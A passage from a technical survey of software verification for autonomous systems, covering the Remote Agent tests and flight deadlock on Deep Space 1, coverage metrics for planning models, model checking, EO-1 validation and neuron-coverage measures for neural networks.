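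The six-day plan had slack between activities, so the planner could fit in each new one without undoing earlier choices. The two-day plan had no slack, so the search had to backtrack. Smith and colleagues contradict themselves, writing that the new plan exposed no new bugs and later that it caused new convergence failures. Nayak and colleagues support the later claim. They count 22 requests for changes to the planner in 1999, after 211 problem reports in the main test period, and attribute most of the 22 to searches that ran out of time. They name the compressed schedule as one cause, along with the long turns and the interactions among three parameters.

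By then the project team was reluctant to fix bugs, because each fix altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests and there was little time to repeat them. The board that controlled changes to the Remote Agent rejected 6 of the last 10 requests. In many cases it preferred to fly with a known bug and restrict the plan so that the bug would not occur.

Tests of a wider range of goals might have given earlier warning. Smith and colleagues calculated that 140 parameters could describe any mission plan with up to three goals of each type. All-pairs testing would then need 175 cases with three values per parameter, or 337 with five, which is about seven weeks' work at the team's usual pace. But many of the generated plans would contain goals that no planner could achieve together. The testers would need a program to remove these, because otherwise they could not tell whether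 a failure was the planner's fault. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals can be achieved together is at least as hard as planning, so the program could catch only the simpler conflicts.

### Testing at the boundaries

It was too late to build a new test set around the two-day plan, so the team concentrated on one variation, the time at which a fault might force the spacecraft to make a new plan. A fault could occur in any of the plan's 172,800 seconds.

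The engineers first arranged the two-day plan to avoid the harmful interactions they knew about, no matter when replanning happened. They then used their knowledge of the domain model to work out by hand the planning start times at which the structure of the resulting plan would change. For example, an activity might fit before the next photograph if planning started at one moment but not if it started a minute later. They found 25 such boundaries and wrote 88 tests with start times at, near or between them.

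The 88 tests revealed two new bugs. The results also indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. The team prepared a procedure in case this happened. There were about 2,000 times fewer tests than possible start times. This is a large reduction, but it is just over three orders of magnitude, not the more than four that Bernard and colleagues report.

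The saving depends on the planner behaving similarly throughout the interval between two boundaries. These intervals are equivalence classes, like the cloud levels in the ACTIONS table, but the engineers derived them from the domain model instead of guessing. They could do this only after the model had stopped changing. Smith and colleagues wanted to automate this analysis and proposed metrics based on the model's constraints.

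### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Its planner produced a correct first plan but backtracked much more than it had in a ground test the day before. The team later discovered that the onboard file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on the ground.

The next morning, the ion engine should have stopped, but the command never came. The executive had locked up. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace the failure to two threads, parts of a program that run concurrently, which used signals to wake each other:

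1. One thread checked whether a new signal had arrived, found none and decided to go to sleep until the next one.
2. Before it fell asleep, the other thread sent a signal.
3. The first thread went to sleep without noticing the signal, and the other waited for a reply.

Each thread was now waiting for the other, which is called deadlock. Programmers can prevent this by placing the check and the step that puts the thread to sleep in a critical section, code that other threads cannot interrupt, so that no signal can arrive between the two steps. This part of the executive lacked this protection.

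The planner's all-pairs tests could not have caught the bug because it was in the executive. Similar tests of the executive would probably have missed it too, because the deadlock depended on the exact order in which the processor ran the two threads. Choosing a program's inputs does not control that order, and testing every combination of inputs would not have changed this. According to Bernard and colleagues, the same two threads had raced thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. The deadlock appeared in less than a day in flight, although Havelund and colleagues report that it had not appeared in over 300 hours of tests on the flight system testbed.

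Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that the team chose tests to exercise the domain models and tested the underlying engines only as a side effect. They considered this reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years with many different models, but not for newer code.

A model checker can systematically explore the possible orders of execution. In 1997, Havelund's group applied a model checker called SPIN to another part of the executive and found five errors, including one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. The programmers wrote the faulty code after that study ended. After the failure in flight, the group gave itself a weekend to find the bug without help from the Remote Agent team. It picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code and rewrote the essential part in Java, and the checker found the deadlock. However, the group had an advantage because some members recognised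 the pattern from 1997. Model checking also required a heavily simplified version of the program, and building the 1997 version had taken about 12 person-weeks.

The Remote Agent team wrote a fix within hours, but the project chose not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team prepared a six-hour plan and ran it on 21 May with the bug still in place. A lost message left the Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error was harmless. Together, the two runs met all the experiment's objectives.

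The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues added that they had no objective measure of its reliability. It had worked for little more than a day, on plans close to those they had tested.

### Measuring combinations in existing tests and data

The Remote Agent team built its test set to cover pairs. Engineers can also take tests written for other reasons and count the combinations they include. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe a method they first developed for spacecraft software with 82 variables and 7,489 tests. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs. The method also lists the missing combinations, so testers can write cases for them.

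Pairwise coverage can be measured as the share of all possible value pairs that appear in the tests, or more strictly as the share of input pairs for which every value combination appears. Suppose a program has four on/off inputs and its four tests are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible value pairs, so coverage is 79% by the first measure. Only two of the six input pairs have all four value combinations, so coverage is 33% by the second. The 82% reported for the spacecraft software uses the second measure.

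The Remote Agent's deadlock is a counterexample to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's argument that engineers can be confident software works for the input combinations in passing tests, since the executive had passed the same tests many times. The argument is weaker still for learned components. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many conventional bugs appear every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test is enough to reveal them. A learned component adjusts its values over many training examples, and a combination that occurs once may have almost no effect. In a wildfire training set, one picture of a city fire under heavy cloud would cover that combination, but the network would probably learn little from it.

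Lanus and colleagues therefore count how often each combination occurs in the training data. They tried this on one public data set with several older machine-learning algorithms. Uneven frequencies sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Standard methods for ranking the importance of input features did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it. Engineers can use the counts to find rare combinations, but they have no rule for how many examples of each they need.

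Another measure compares two data sets, such as the one used for training and one from the place where the component will work. If A and B are the sets of value combinations that occur in each, the share of A that is missing from B is

|A \ B| ÷ |A|

Kuhn (2021), in *Assured Autonomy*, illustrates this with a model that detects aeroplanes in satellite images, using one data set of 21,151 images from Southern California and another of 10,849 from Northern California. The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges, which gives 594 possible pairs of ranges from different features. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. A model trained on the larger, southern set lost accuracy on northern images, but one trained on the smaller, northern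 set did not lose accuracy on southern images.

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by researchers from NIST and Virginia Tech, argues that the measure could have predicted this result. But this is a single example, explained after the result was known, and Kuhn himself wrote that much more work was needed to understand how the measure relates to accuracy. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) instead used combination coverage to select difficult test sets of handwritten digits. NIST and Virginia Tech now teach engineers to examine their data with the CoDEX tool, as part of a project described in NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*.

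All these measures depend on how engineers divide the input into parameters. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests software that answers questions about pictures, shows how much this matters. Suppose testers can alter both the picture and the question in five ways, each at three strengths. If they treat the 15 altered pictures as values of one parameter and the 15 altered questions as values of another, 100% pairwise coverage requires testing all 225 combinations. If they make the type and strength of each alteration separate parameters, it requires only 25 tests.

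## Measuring coverage of a planning or diagnosis model

Tests can cover every pair of input values and still leave parts of the domain model unused. If no test leads the planner to schedule a transmission, for example, an error in the constraints on transmissions will go unnoticed. Engineers can look for such gaps by counting the parts of the model that the tests use, instead of the combinations of inputs. Smith and colleagues knew of no metric that did this when they tested the Remote Agent's planner, and they later proposed two, constraint coverage and goal-interaction coverage.

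### Constraints and conflicts between goals

Constraint coverage is the share of the model's constraints that the test plans use, with a constraint counted once for each activity it applies to. Suppose a spacecraft has 200 watts of power, and its model allows an activity only while enough power is free. Heating a thruster takes 60 watts, running an instrument takes 90 and transmitting takes 120. If the test plans heat the thruster and run the instrument but never transmit, they cover two of the constraint's three applications, or 67%. These tests would all pass even if someone had typed 12 watts instead of 120 for transmitting.

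Three plans with one activity each would raise constraint coverage to 100%, but none of them would come near the 200-watt limit. Goal-interaction coverage counts the different ways goals can conflict. Heating four thrusters at once would take 240 watts, running three instruments would take 270, and heating two thrusters while running one instrument would take 210. The tests should include all three cases, because each requires the planner to spread the activities over time. A team without time to test every conflict could test only the strongest conflicts.

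Coverage metrics would also reduce repeat testing. The Remote Agent team reran its whole test set for each release, partly because nobody knew which parts of the model each test exercised. With that information, the team could have rerun only the tests that used the changed parts. According to Tech Briefs, the program that Smith and Feather wrote to check plans did produce a limited version of this information, in the form of "simple metrics" on the constraints exercised in testing.

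A plan can satisfy a constraint without testing it. For example, any plan that never switches the camera on satisfies the rule "if the camera is on, its cover is open". Engineers therefore need to know whether each part of a rule affected the result.

### Testing each condition in a rule

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly tests exercise rules made of true-or-false conditions. Each condition must take both values during the tests, and the tests must show that changing that condition alone can change the rule's result. Aviation standards require MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

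Take the rule that the camera may take a picture if its cover is open (A) and the recorder is on (B). Three tests are enough:

| Test | A: cover open | B: recorder on | A and B: picture allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2 | False | True | False |
| 3 | True | False | False |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B. The fourth combination, with both conditions false, adds nothing by this standard, because changing either condition alone would still leave the result false. For ten conditions joined by "and", 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations are enough.

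Full MC/DC coverage can miss a wrong rule, even one with only two conditions. Tests 2 and 3 would fail if a programmer had mistakenly written "A or B", but all three tests would pass if the programmer had written "A equals B". Only the omitted combination would reveal that the software allowed a picture with the cover closed and the recorder off.

### Rules about sequences of events

Many spacecraft rules concern a sequence of events, such as "the probe eventually reports through its main or its backup antenna". Unique First Cause (UFC) coverage, which Whalen, Rajan and colleagues introduced in 2006, extends MC/DC to such rules. A condition is the unique first cause if it alone makes the rule true at the first moment the rule is satisfied. In the test for the main antenna, the probe must report through that antenna before it uses the backup, and a second test reverses the order. A complete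 test set also includes cases in which the rule fails.

*Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, by Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, uses this idea to test domain models with the planner itself. Its example is a rover with a navigator, an instrument and a commander that receives instructions from scientists. The planner was Europa 2, which produced plans for NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Engineers had to check those plans by hand against the flight rules, which every plan must satisfy, before the next Martian day. They also wrote test cases for Europa 2 by hand, without any measure of coverage.

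The method has four steps:

1. An engineer picks a flight rule, here "all instruments must be stowed when moving".
2. The engineer writes it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. With p for "moving" and q for "stowed", the rule is G(¬p ∨ q): at every moment, the rover is not moving or its instruments are stowed.
3. From this, the engineer derives trap formulas. Each one describes the plans that would count as a particular test.
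4. The engineer turns each trap formula into an extra planning goal and runs the planner. Any plan it finds is the test case.

The example rule needs three tests. In the formulas, "X U Y" means that X holds until Y becomes true.

| What the test shows | Trap formula | Behaviour required | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing satisfies the rule | (¬p ∨ q) U (p ∧ q) | The rover drives with its instruments stowed | A plan |
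| Standing still satisfies the rule | (¬p ∨ q) U (¬p ∧ ¬q) | The rover stands still with an instrument out | A plan |
| The rule can be broken | (¬p ∨ q) U (p ∧ ¬q) | The rover drives with an instrument out | No plan |

In the first two tests, the rest of the plan must also obey the rule. As with MC/DC, one combination is unnecessary. When the rover stands still with its instruments stowed, either condition alone would satisfy the rule, so this case doesn't show the effect of either one.

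The formulas in the table follow Raimondi and colleagues' general definition. In their worked example, the first two formulas have their labels swapped, and the rover must stand still with its instruments stowed until the final condition occurs.

For the fourth step, they added a timeline to the model for each part of the formula. For instance, one timeline is true whenever the navigator is driving, and another is true whenever the instrument is stowed. The extra goal requires the first part of the formula to be true at the start and the second to become true before the first stops being true. In the standing-still test, the rover starts parked with its instrument stowed and takes it out without moving.

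Europa 2 found plans for both permitted behaviours in under 30 seconds each. For the forbidden behaviour, it stopped without finding a plan after about ten minutes, as the team had hoped. The two plans are limited evidence because each covers a finite period, while the rule applies at all times, including after the plan ends.

### PDVer and the Rovers domain

In *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009) automated the translation from rules to goals. PDVer works with models in PDDL, a standard language for planning competitions, and its users do not need to know about coverage metrics. It uses a stricter definition of coverage than UFC. In the antenna example, the main antenna would count as tested only if the probe never used the backup, because the later report through the backup would satisfy the rule even without the main antenna.

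The team used the MIPS-XXL planner to try PDVer on Rovers, a model of a science rover from the fifth International Planning Competition. The first rule tested was that if the rover is at a place, it eventually analyses the rock there. To test the condition "at a place", PDVer had the planner search for a plan in which the rule holds only because the rover is somewhere else. The planner found no such plan when PDVer applied this requirement to every place at once, but it found one when the team named a single place.

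For the first result, the goal that Raimondi and colleagues print requires the rover to be at none of the places, which is presumably impossible because it has to start at one of them. They instead attribute the result to the rover being unable to visit every place. This example suggests that the results are harder for users to interpret than they claim.

The second rule was that if the rover has analysed the soil at a place, it eventually transmits the data. The test of the transmission also produced no plan, because the problem included no soil analysis at that place. Of the three tests, one produced a plan and two failed, but neither failure was due to an error in the domain model. The failures were still useful because they identified conditions that the planner could not exercise in that problem. The trial does not show how many errors PDVer would find in a flight model or give an overall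 coverage figure.

Planners also miss plans that exist, which makes a failure harder to interpret:

| Behaviour tested | Planner finds a plan | Planner finds no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The test has covered it | The model rules it out, or the planner missed it |
| Forbidden | The model contains an error | The model rules it out, or the planner missed it |

The bottom-right case is the most dangerous. A planner that runs out of time while looking for a forbidden plan has not shown that the model is safe, though the result may look like success. Engineers need an exhaustive search to rule out such a plan.

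### Model checking

A model checker performs such a search by starting from the model's initial states, following every permitted transition and recording the states it visits. If it reaches a state that breaks a rule, it outputs the sequence of steps that led there, known as a counterexample. A test follows one sequence at a time, usually one that somebody thought of. Pecheur adds that engineers can check a model long before there is working software to test.

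Model-based components suit this method because the domain model is already abstract and needs less simplification than the code of the Remote Agent's executive did. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that translates models for Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis software, into the language of a checker called SMV. A Livingstone model lists each component's working and broken modes and the conditions for moving between them. Exactly one of these conditions should hold at each step. If two held, the component would have to enter two modes at once, and if none did, it would have no next mode. SMV can check for both errors and for violations of rules such as "whenever the heater is on, the temperature is high".

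Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV processed it in less than a minute because it uses logical conditions to represent whole sets of states at once. Every state was also within three transitions of the start, so the search took few steps. The engineers could check, for example, whether the plant could recover from failures.

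The Ames group also hand-translated a small planning model of a robot, written in the same language as the Remote Agent's planner models, for three model checkers. The checkers found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi, which examine states one by one, took about 30 seconds each. None of the three could handle the model's timing information, so the translation left it out. The checks therefore could not cover much of what could go wrong in a planner whose activities depend on start times and durations.

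The main obstacle is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as a model gets larger. Twenty components with four modes each have 4²⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A checker that examined a million per second would need almost 13 days, or about 36 years for 25 components. Processing sets of states instead of individual ones often avoids this, but in the worst case the descriptions of the sets also grow exponentially. Engineers then have to simplify the model or check a smaller version, and a rule that holds for four components may fail for five.

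Even a complete search of the domain model does not test the program that uses it. The planner may still fail to find a plan that exists, and as Pecheur points out, a diagnosis program may lack the sensor data to identify a fault.

A rule can also hold only because the model contains an error. If an error prevented the rover from ever moving, a model checker would correctly report that the instruments were always stowed during driving. The tests that Raimondi and colleagues propose would expose this error, because the planner would find no plan in which the rover drives. Engineers can also expose it by using the model checker to test whether the rover can reach a driving state.

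The more recent *A Comprehensive Approach to On-board Autonomy Verification and Validation* (Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri, 2021) presents a prototype that uses one formal model to generate and check plans, monitor their execution and diagnose faults. The paper evaluates the prototype on three case studies inspired by real projects. Sharing a model prevents the planner and the diagnosis software from contradicting each other, but an error in the model can affect both.

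### Counterexamples that no planner would follow

A model checker may report a dangerous sequence of actions that the planner would never choose. Shrinah and Eder (2018) argue in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* that engineers who try to remove such sequences may restrict the model unnecessarily and block useful plans.

Smith et al. used Spin to check whether a planner could waste resources. The planner had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data. The spacecraft's buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could free space in it. Spin found a sequence that ran these two activities while the buffer was still empty and then filled it with four blocks, leaving no room for the fifth. Shrinah and Eder object that this sequence does not achieve the goal, so no sound planner would return it as a plan. The sequence may still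 be worth knowing about, because a planner could reach the same dead end during its search and lose time backtracking, which was a common cause of failure in the Remote Agent's tests.

Their remedy is to keep the planning goal in the check. The model checker looks for a sequence that breaks the safety rule and also achieves the goal:

F(¬safe) ∧ F(goal)

Here F means "at some point". The engineers also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal is achieved, because a planner would stop there.

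Shrinah and Eder show why both changes are necessary with a model of a cave diver, who uses one oxygen tank for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. The safety rule is that the diver must never be inside the cave, away from the entrance, without oxygen. The goal is to photograph a location and return to the surface. They ran four checks:

- Without a goal, the checker sent the diver into the cave with one tank, which left no oxygen for the return.
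- With only the photograph as the goal, the diver took it and was then stranded.
- With the full goal but no stopping rule, the diver completed the task, went back in and was stranded.
- With the full goal and the stopping rule, the checker found no counterexample.

Spin and MIPS-XXL agreed on the first, second and fourth checks, and Shrinah and Eder ran the third only with Spin.

The last result applies to one goal and one starting state, so engineers have to repeat the check for each combination the mission may use. The list could be long for a spacecraft that replans after faults, as the Remote Agent did, because each fault can leave it in a different state. The proof also assumes that the planner never adds unnecessary actions, but some planners do. If a planner might send the diver on a needless second swim, the check could miss a real danger.

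The effect on computing time varies. In trials on artificial models without errors, Spin examined fewer states than in an ordinary check because it stopped at the goal. MIPS-XXL examined more when the goal was more than three steps away, because the extra condition made its model more complicated. When an error came before the goal, both tools had to keep searching until they also found a way to reach the goal.

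### How engineers validated the EO-1 science agent

The software NASA flew on the Earth Observing-1 satellite (EO-1) used domain models that a team validated for regular use. The software detected events such as floods and volcanic eruptions in the satellite's images and scheduled further observations. A planner called CASPER chose the activities, and an executive called SCL turned them into detailed commands. Each had its own model of the spacecraft. SCL checked CASPER's activities, and the satellite's existing flight software checked SCL's commands.

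EO-1 had been in orbit for about three years, so the team could compare its models with real operations. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, describe how CASPER planned observations that the ground team had already carried out. If CASPER put two commands in a different order than the ground team had, its model might lack a constraint. The team also replayed recorded satellite data to check that the models predicted the right effects at the right times. Spacecraft engineers and operators then reviewed the models.

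In a separate safety review, specialists listed possible hazards and safeguards for each one. For example, the Hyperion camera could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. CASPER therefore scheduled a command to turn the camera off whenever it scheduled one to turn it on. SCL turned the camera off if it stayed on too long, and the flight software provided another cut-off.

The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This kept the two consistent, but it could also copy an error from the model into the checks. In an example from Cichy and colleagues, the text and code comments require Hyperion's cover to be open during calibration, but the constraint and the check generated from it require the cover to be "closed". Either the description or the constraint is wrong, and comparing the model with the checks would not reveal the mistake.

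Testing two values of each parameter in every combination would have taken more than 68 billion tests of a few hours each. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, a plan written by Chien, Cichy and colleagues before the flight, proposed about 150 all-values tests and fewer than 100 all-pairs tests, following the Remote Agent team. The later account by Cichy and colleagues mentions neither set. It describes tests of the normal mission, tests with randomly varied parameters, and tests in which the simulator introduced unexpected events. Most of the random values lay in or near the normal range, although some tests deliberately favoured extremes. The account gives no figure for coverage of parameter pairs or of the models' constraints.

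The paper reports the amount of simulated operation instead. In the first six months of validation, the team ran over 300 seven-day test cases, which total more than six years of simulated operation. Before a version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a year of simulated time on ordinary workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds. At seven days per case, this is about 52 cases on the workstations, the least realistic equipment, and only one on the testbeds, the most realistic. The testbeds ran in real time, so a longer requirement would have delayed each version.

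One simulator compared the results with the constraints in CASPER's own model. Like the Remote Agent team, the engineers also wrote an oracle that did not use the models. This oracle was a safety monitor that checked the commands sent to the spacecraft for violations of the safety and operating constraints. But its constraints came from the same reviews as the models', so a hazard that the reviewers had overlooked could be missing from both. The team focused on safety because it could tolerate a missed observation but not damage to the satellite.

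EO-1 made its first autonomous science observation in January 2004, and the software was running the satellite's normal operations by 2005. The checks on the models continued in flight. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) explain in *Safe Agents in Space* that SCL checked the spacecraft's state before each command and again when the command should have taken effect. CASPER compared the incoming data with its predictions, changed the plan if necessary and reported the differences to the ground, where engineers could use them to find errors in the model.

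## Measuring coverage of a neural network

Engineers can list and count the constraints in a domain model, but a trained neural network consists of a short program and a large table of numbers, with no such constraints to list. Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage by recording which parts of the network respond when the tests run. In a series of studies since 2019, researchers have questioned whether tests with higher coverage of this kind find more faults.

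### Why code coverage is not enough

A network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Many networks use rectified neurons, which output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The program repeats this calculation for every neuron. Training changes only the weights, so a network that detects wildfires uses much the same program as one that estimates the distance to a satellite. Processing a single image usually executes every line of the program.

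In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks that recognised digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious software. For each network, ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code but strongly activated only 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons. In *MBSwE for Autonomous Systems with Reuse*, a report for NASA, Schumann and He (2020) consider code coverage meaningless for such software and warn that even full MC/DC coverage of a network's code gives no information about whether its answers are correct. They also list the coverage of training and test data as a gap in current assurance methods.

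### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a threshold, t:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t in at least one test ÷ all neurons

The formula printed in their paper requires the output to exceed t in every test, but their text makes clear that one test is enough.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure means very little without it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured eight networks with outputs scaled to between 0 and 1. On average, the original test images covered 86% of neurons with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75.

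A tiny network shows what full neuron coverage can miss. It has one input, x, and two rectified neurons, and it adds their outputs:

h₁ = max(0, x)  h₂ = max(0, −x)  y = h₁ + h₂ = |x|

Suppose that x can be anything from −6 to 6 and the requirement is that y never exceeds 3.

| Test | h₁ | h₂ | y | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Met |
| x = −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Met |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Broken |

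With a threshold of 0, the tests at 1 and −1 activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. The test at 5 activates no new neuron, and a team that stopped at full coverage would not run it. Yet the network breaks the requirement over half of its operating domain.

Three of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested detect malicious PDF files. The complete test set activated 100% of the neurons in these networks. The DeepXplore program then altered 2,000 of the test files and found between 789 and 1,253 cases per network in which the three disagreed about whether a file was malicious, so at least one of them was wrong in each case.

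### Counting ranges and pairs

A finer metric, k-multisection neuron coverage, considers how strongly each neuron responds. Engineers record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divide this range into k sections:

range coverage = sections reached by the tests ÷ (k × number of neurons)

If the training data for the small network ran from −6 to 6, each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 6. With three sections per neuron, the tests at 1 and −1 reach only two of the six sections, or 33%. Any test that reaches a top section has an output above 4, so full coverage would reveal the fault.

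But this success depends on where the limit lies. If the requirement allowed outputs up to 5, tests at ±1, ±3 and ±4.5 would reach all six sections and pass, but the network would still fail at 5.5. The coverage calculation uses the network, the training data and the tests, but not the requirement. A network can therefore have the same coverage whether or not it meets the requirement.

Neuron boundary coverage counts responses outside the range seen in training:

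boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

A rectified neuron cannot output less than zero. If every neuron in a network is rectified and was inactive for at least one training example, no neuron's output can fall below its training range, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. A related metric, strong neuron activation coverage, avoids this problem by counting only outputs above the training range.

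*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC to networks. One of its metrics, sign-sign coverage, treats a neuron as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover this pair if both neurons switch between active and inactive from one test to the other, while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer keeps its state. In the small network, tests at 0 and 1 cover the pair h₁ and y, and tests at 0 and −1 cover h₂ and y. These three tests pass and give full coverage, but they don't reveal the failure at 5. The metric also requires a lot of computation, since two adjacent layers of 200 neurons each already contain 40,000 pairs.

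Thresholds and sections are arbitrary, so Yuan and colleagues (2023) designed neural coverage (NLC), which uses neither. It measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC does not qualify as a coverage metric. NLC has no maximum, so a team cannot set a target such as 90%, and adding tests can lower its value. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Keeping those tests and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

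Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the coverage value, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, and recommended that engineers report coverage separately for each layer.

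### Measuring distance from the training data

An image may be difficult for a network because it differs from the training images, even if it activates the same neurons. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposes a measure of this difference. The outputs of a chosen set of neurons for an input form its activation trace, and the method compares the trace of a test input with those of the training data.

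Likelihood-based surprise depends on how densely the training traces cluster around the test's trace:

f(x) = (1/N) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

surprise = −log f(x)

Here a(x) is the trace of the test, a(xᵢ) is the trace of one of the N training examples, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two traces are close. A test far from all the training examples has a low density and therefore a high surprise.

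Distance-based surprise is simpler, but works only for networks that sort inputs into classes:

surprise = distance to the nearest training trace in the same class ÷ distance from that trace to the nearest one in another class

Suppose a rover's network labels a new picture as sand. If the nearest sand picture in the training data is at a distance of 2 from the new picture, and the nearest training picture of anything else is at a distance of 4 from that training sand picture, the surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. A picture with distances of 6 and 4 has a surprise of 1.5. A network that estimates the distance to a satellite has no classes, so its engineers would need the likelihood-based version of surprise.

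To turn surprise into coverage, engineers choose an upper limit and divide the values below it into equal buckets:

surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test ÷ all buckets

The limit matters because an input can be arbitrarily strange. A photograph of a cat would have a high surprise score for a Mars terrain classifier but would be useless as a test. The number of buckets also matters because each test falls into only one. With ten buckets, ten pictures could give 100% coverage.

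High surprise indicates that an input is unlike the training data, but the network may still handle it correctly. If the training data for the small network ran only from −2 to 2, the test at 5 would be far from all of it and therefore worth running. If the data ran from −6 to 6, the same test would have low surprise, even though the output would be just as wrong.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested whether surprise could detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They fitted a simple classifier to the surprise values of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on another 9,000 of each. On a standard measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the classifier scored up to 100% for handwritten digits and 94.53% for small colour photographs. This is good evidence that surprise can detect deliberate alterations,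 but it does not show how well surprise predicts mistakes on ordinary images.

Surprise adequacy can be slow to calculate because each test must be compared with the training data. With 60,000 training images and 10,000 tests, this could take 600 million comparisons. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, released a version that reduces the time by up to 97%. According to *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a team at the camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other metrics and chose a different one, partly because the calculation did not scale to its data.

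### Covering the data instead of the network

Developers retrain a network many times, and each retraining changes what its neurons respond to, so they have to measure activation-based coverage again. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) therefore recommends using metrics that do not depend on the network's structure alongside those that do.

One such metric is input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2023. It uses a second network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. These numbers are called latent features. Engineers divide each feature into ranges and then measure coverage of their combinations, as the NIST researchers do with hand-picked parameters:

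feature coverage = combinations of feature ranges in the tests ÷ all combinations of feature ranges

Ten features with five ranges each give C(10, 2) × 5² = 1,125 pairs of ranges from different features. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues report that this metric correlates strongly with fault detection.

The features come from the data, so nobody has to think of every parameter in advance. An autoencoder might have picked up the fires cut off by image edges, which the ACTIONS table left out. But a feature may have no clear meaning to an engineer, who then has trouble deciding which picture to take to fill a gap. The autoencoder also learns only from available images, so if none of them shows a satellite with a torn insulation blanket, it is unlikely to learn a feature for one.

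Other methods group similar images into clusters and count the clusters that the tests reach. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues applied one of these methods to a standard set of 10,000 test photographs and found that 40 clusters described it best. Forty photographs, one from each cluster, would give 100% coverage. Full coverage rules out large gaps, but it does not show how many images a team needs from each cluster.

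*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a similar objection to neuron coverage. A network's neurons respond to features that were common in its training data. If the test set has the same biases as the training set, it may activate nearly all the neurons and still lack conditions the network will encounter in use.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

Pei and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that they do. First, different neurons seemed to respond to different features. In a digit-recognition network, two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and shared 74, while images of different digits shared 46. Second, neuron coverage appeared to help DeepXplore generate better tests.

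DeepXplore takes several networks that do the same job and an input on which they agree. It calculates how small changes to the input would affect the networks, then changes the input step by step, both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Disagreement serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the new inputs.

In three trials on handwritten digits, adding this second goal raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. The generated images differed from their originals by 7% to 30% more, which Pei and colleagues interpreted as greater diversity. The program also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, a trade they defended by arguing that many disagreements can have the same cause. Their diversity measure is weak support, however, because it records how much each image changed, and a heavily altered image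 is not necessarily a more useful test.

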